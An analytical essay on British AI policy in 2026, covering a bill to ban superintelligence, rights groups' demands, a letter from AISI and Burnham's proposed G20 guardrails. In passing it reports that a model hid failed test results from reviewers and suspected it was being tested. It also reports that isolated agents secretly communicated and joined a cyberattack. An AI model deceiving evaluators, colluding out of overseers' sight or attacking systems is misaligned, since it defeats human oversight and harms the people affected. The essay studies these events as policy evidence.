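Burnham had begun by moving AISI to the Cabinet Office and giving the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table. On 9 September the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked him in the Commons about Anthropic's decision to keep its latest model from AISI. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it "could be the source of solutions to keeping us safer", according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. That day the Cabinet Office promised further testing but did not mention a law.

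Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had just resigned, saying that the race to build self-improving superintelligence was "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger, who stayed at the company, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years above 10%. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, then wrote to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD to ask for a treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence".

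### Alex Sobel's bill

On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. ControlAI had drafted the bill, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). It would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems. It would also require the government to monitor and restrict their precursors and to lead negotiations on an international agreement.

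The bill's limits on precursors to superintelligence would probably matter most at first, because they could affect companies now. A ban on superintelligence itself would change little, since nobody has built it. But, like Sobel's data centre amendment, the bill could not apply to American data centres.

That may be why ControlAI combined the bill with an appeal for diplomacy. In a letter dated 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back the bill and to use the G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. They wanted "a coalition of the willing to tackle this national and international security threat" (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The signatories included 15 former ministers, the former head of the civil service Robin Butler, and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland.

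This letter is better evidence of support for a ban than ControlAI's campaign statement, which did not mention a ban and had 93 signatories at Westminster by May. The same people may not have signed both, but ControlAI does not seem to have lost much support by asking for more. Signing the letter was still a small commitment. Backbench bills seldom become law without the government's help, so the signatories did not have to settle how a ban would be enforced or what it might cost in investment.

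The government replied that it did not support the bill. In Stan's summary, it considered the bill "not the right approach". The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was scheduled in the Commons for 13 November. Reuters and the Associated Press did not mention the bill when they covered Burnham's plans two weeks later.

### Narayan's claim that Britain already had a ban

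Narayan gave fuller reasons at Labour's autumn conference. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he told a Politico event he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it "currently illegal" to develop a frontier language model based on the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its rivals.

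John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Developers can lawfully train a model on material they own or have licensed. Owners can sue developers who copy their work without permission, but those developers are unlikely to have committed a crime. Buyers thought Narayan was really describing how difficult and expensive it would be to license enough data.

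Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to the closest British test case, in which the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence that Stability AI had trained the model in Britain. A company could therefore avoid Narayan's "ban" by training its model abroad.

Copyright is also a poor substitute for a safety law, because it doesn't depend on how dangerous a model is. A developer with enough licensed data could lawfully build a very dangerous one. Narayan's point about infrastructure fits even less well with the government's other policies. Ministers had spent almost two years trying to attract data centres and supply them with power, and Matt Clifford had asked for copyright rules at least as competitive as the EU's. If those policies succeeded, the obstacles Narayan relied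 on would shrink.

He could have argued instead that a British ban would achieve little while companies trained their models elsewhere. That would have been a reason to seek an international agreement, which the parliamentarians had also asked for, and Burnham was already moving toward one. He told the same conference that he would put AI "centre stage" during the G20 presidency, and that a "new global code" would follow to capture AI's benefits "whilst being clear-eyed about its risks".

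### A wider bill for human rights

Rights and accountability groups were asking for a different law. In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The MPs and peers based their case on equality and non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, and the right to an effective remedy. Ministers under Starmer had already ruled out an all-encompassing bill.

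The government should have answered the committee by 14 November but missed the deadline. Three days later ten campaigners, lawyers and researchers wrote to Burnham. They came from bodies including Big Brother Watch, Privacy International, JUSTICE, Action for Race Equality and Open Rights Group, which had already petitioned him. They cited systems that had cost Black people access to housing and welfare, and others that officials used without proper scrutiny in decisions about refugees. They asked for a bill that would, at minimum:

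- place mandatory duties on those responsible for AI at every stage, from development to use;
- prohibit AI technologies that are fundamentally incompatible with human rights;
- guarantee an independent oversight body with enough power and money to hold people to account;
- ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law;
- contain no exceptions that would weaken the protection of rights.

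The last demand conflicted most directly with how ministers had talked about AI since February 2025. The convention allows governments to exempt activities that protect national security, so the signatories wanted more than it requires. A bill without such an exemption could cover police, border and intelligence systems, which ministers would want to exclude.

The signatories quoted Burnham's promise to be "clear-eyed" about risk and asked him to turn it into law. They treated the protection of rights as reason enough to regulate, without arguing, as Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute had in January 2025, that regulation would help the economy. In that sense they opposed the government's priorities rather than adapting to them.

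### AISI's letter

In the last full week of November a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take some services offline. On Monday 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that the speed and nature of the attack indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. Investigators had not yet identified them, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

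His larger argument came from a letter that AISI's directors had sent him the day before, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). He had asked them to publish it. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a more capable successor, which designs another, with little or no human involvement.

According to the Russian business magazine Inc. Russia, the directors began by citing data showing that the average OpenAI researcher already directed almost six working days' worth of AI labour every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic had recorded no fully autonomous development of a new model.

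They argued that partial automation could be dangerous too. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and any mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Governments may also find out late, because companies use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them.

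*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account, gives longer extracts. The directors wrote that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. Faisal also describes AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which hid failed results from reviewers and suspected in 85% of runs that it was being tested. When the model reviewed records for safety violations, it missed known violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also read a model's reasoning. If Faisal has reported this surprising result correctly, it weakens the idea that AI can reliably check AI.

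Burnham quoted the directors' conclusion that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The directors believed this but said they "remain highly uncertain" about it. They listed reasons why progress might slow, including shortages of computing power and training data, and AI's difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. Much of their evidence came from the companies' own measurements, which no outsider had audited. Their letter supports preparing for rapid automation but does not show that it will happen.

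### Burnham's guardrails

Burnham proposed four principles, which 10 Downing Street calls guardrails:

1. **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. **Transparency:** developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. **Independent checks:** outside experts can examine whether developers are managing the risks.
4. **Public benefit:** people can be confident that AI is a force for good, "built for science and medicine" and out of the hands of bad actors.

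He wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these principles when they meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. He admitted that the world could not wait that long, so AISI was to publish proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026 and offer its expertise to other countries.

At home, Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before giving evidence, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI.

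None of this creates a legal duty for frontier AI developers. Burnham asked companies to be "transparent and responsible", and Inc. Russia reports that AISI's standards will be voluntary. The compact also faces difficulty in Washington, since America is a G20 member. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, contrasts Burnham's plan with Donald Trump's claim that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. To get Trump's agreement, Burnham may have to accept the kind of vagueness that Britain objected to in Paris.

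Ministers had a more immediate opportunity to legislate in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had reached the Lords. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, citing the July attack on Hugging Face. Lord Birt wanted a single regulator for cyber resilience, an idea the government was resisting. In a letter on the UK Parliament website, a parliamentary committee had also asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the attack. On 30 November, Downing Street promised one amendment to the bill, a review of whether its rules should cover government services. The announcement did not mention powers for AISI.

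### How the guardrails compare with what advocates wanted

The table sets each guardrail beside the closest demands that advocates had made over the previous two years.

| Guardrail | Extreme-risk groups | Rights and accountability groups |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Prohibit superintelligence; give ministers emergency powers to shut down data centres (ControlAI) | Let people challenge automated decisions; ban some AI decisions about vulnerable people (Open Rights Group) |
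| Transparency | Publish safety reports promptly and name outside testers (PauseAI UK) | Reveal what data companies use for training (Full Fact) and where the state uses AI (Open Rights Group) |
| Independent checks | Require proof of safety before release, and licences for developers (ControlAI) | Create a regulator that can order tests and withdraw products (Ada Lovelace Institute) |
| Public benefit | Welcome specialised AI in science and medicine (ControlAI's campaign statement) | Ban uses that violate human rights (the November letter) |

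Burnham's guardrails are closer to the extreme-risk groups' concerns. He put loss of control first, and his praise for AI "built for science and medicine" resembles ControlAI's distinction between useful specialised systems and dangerous general ones. But he did not adopt ControlAI's main demand, a ban on superintelligence. Under his principles, a company could keep trying to build it if people could still step in and outsiders could inspect the work.

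The difference is clearest on recursive self-improvement. In September, after a group of heads of state issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", Brakel (2026) said on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, in *We must pressure AI companies*, that companies must limit their use of recursive self-improvement immediately. Burnham called it a dangerous tipping point but did not ask any company to stop or slow down.

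The guardrails on transparency and independent checks shared some language with rights and accountability groups. But Burnham applied them to how developers manage risk, not to a council's use of a biased program. Downing Street's announcement does not mention discrimination, privacy or redress, the three subjects the human rights committee had based its case on.

Advocates' reactions are poorly documented so far. Early coverage of the announcement mostly quoted politicians, company leaders and commentators. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, said in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country, which is more than Burnham proposed. Tom Ough of UnHerd said Burnham's slowness to become concerned reflected poorly on him. Ough also wanted Britain to expand its data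 centres enormously, so not all critics of Burnham's delay wanted AI to slow down.

### Why Burnham moved

The attacks best explain the timing. In July about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. By early October there were reports that AI agents had acted against government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions then hit Burnham's own government, days before he was due to face MPs. He told them that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase may be due to organisations looking harder for signs of AI.

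However, the attack on the department cannot explain everything Burnham proposed. An attack on a ministry by criminals or a foreign state using AI tools would naturally lead to better cyber defences, which he promised, but not to an international agreement about AI systems that build their own successors. He took that subject mainly from AISI and the heads of the AI companies, as Downing Street said.

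AISI's advice influenced the content of the new position more than its timing. By February 2026 AISI was reporting that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling in under five months, where it had previously taken eight. When Burnham took office five months later, he still seemed to treat AI as a side issue. His conference speech came two months before the directors' letter, so the letter cannot have started the change, though it seems to have made him much more specific. Andrew McDonald of Politico thought Downing Street also felt it needed to "show that it has a grip on the issue".

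Company leaders made the change easier. In a November essay, Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation that included risk assessments, testing, independent evaluators and ways to manage the pace of development. Burnham's second and third guardrails cover similar ground, but he left out managing the pace of development. Because Burnham was asking for less than the head of Anthropic was willing to see in law, he ran little risk of being called hostile to the industry. On the day Burnham spoke to MPs, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety.

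The case for crediting campaigners rests mainly on the G20. More than 70 parliamentarians asked Burnham on 11 September to use the presidency for an agreement on AI, and he promised a global code at the conference that autumn. Campaigners had also done some of the groundwork. In December 2025, Jonathan Berry, a former AI minister who supported ControlAI, had called for binding global rules with "tripwires" and off switches, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

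But the idea of acting through other countries had several sources. Jones had asked for a treaty two days before the parliamentarians' letter. Starmer's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had said in April that Britain would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Britain also needed a theme for its upcoming G20 presidency, and AISI gave it an unusual advantage on this one. The government rejected the one proposal that only campaigners were making, a ban. Breese credits Coxon's resignation, not ControlAI, with bringing superintelligence to wide public attention.

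Some advocates may have had more influence from inside the government, as researchers at AISI. Without their work on loss of control, Burnham would have had much weaker British evidence to cite. The government paid them to advise ministers, so they did not need to win a public argument with them.

Events did not help rights and accountability groups as much. The attack on the benefits system made ministers worry about its security, not about whether it treated claimants fairly. AISI had stopped publishing work on bias, so it had little to tell Burnham about discrimination, and the company leaders he phoned were worried about the pace of frontier development.
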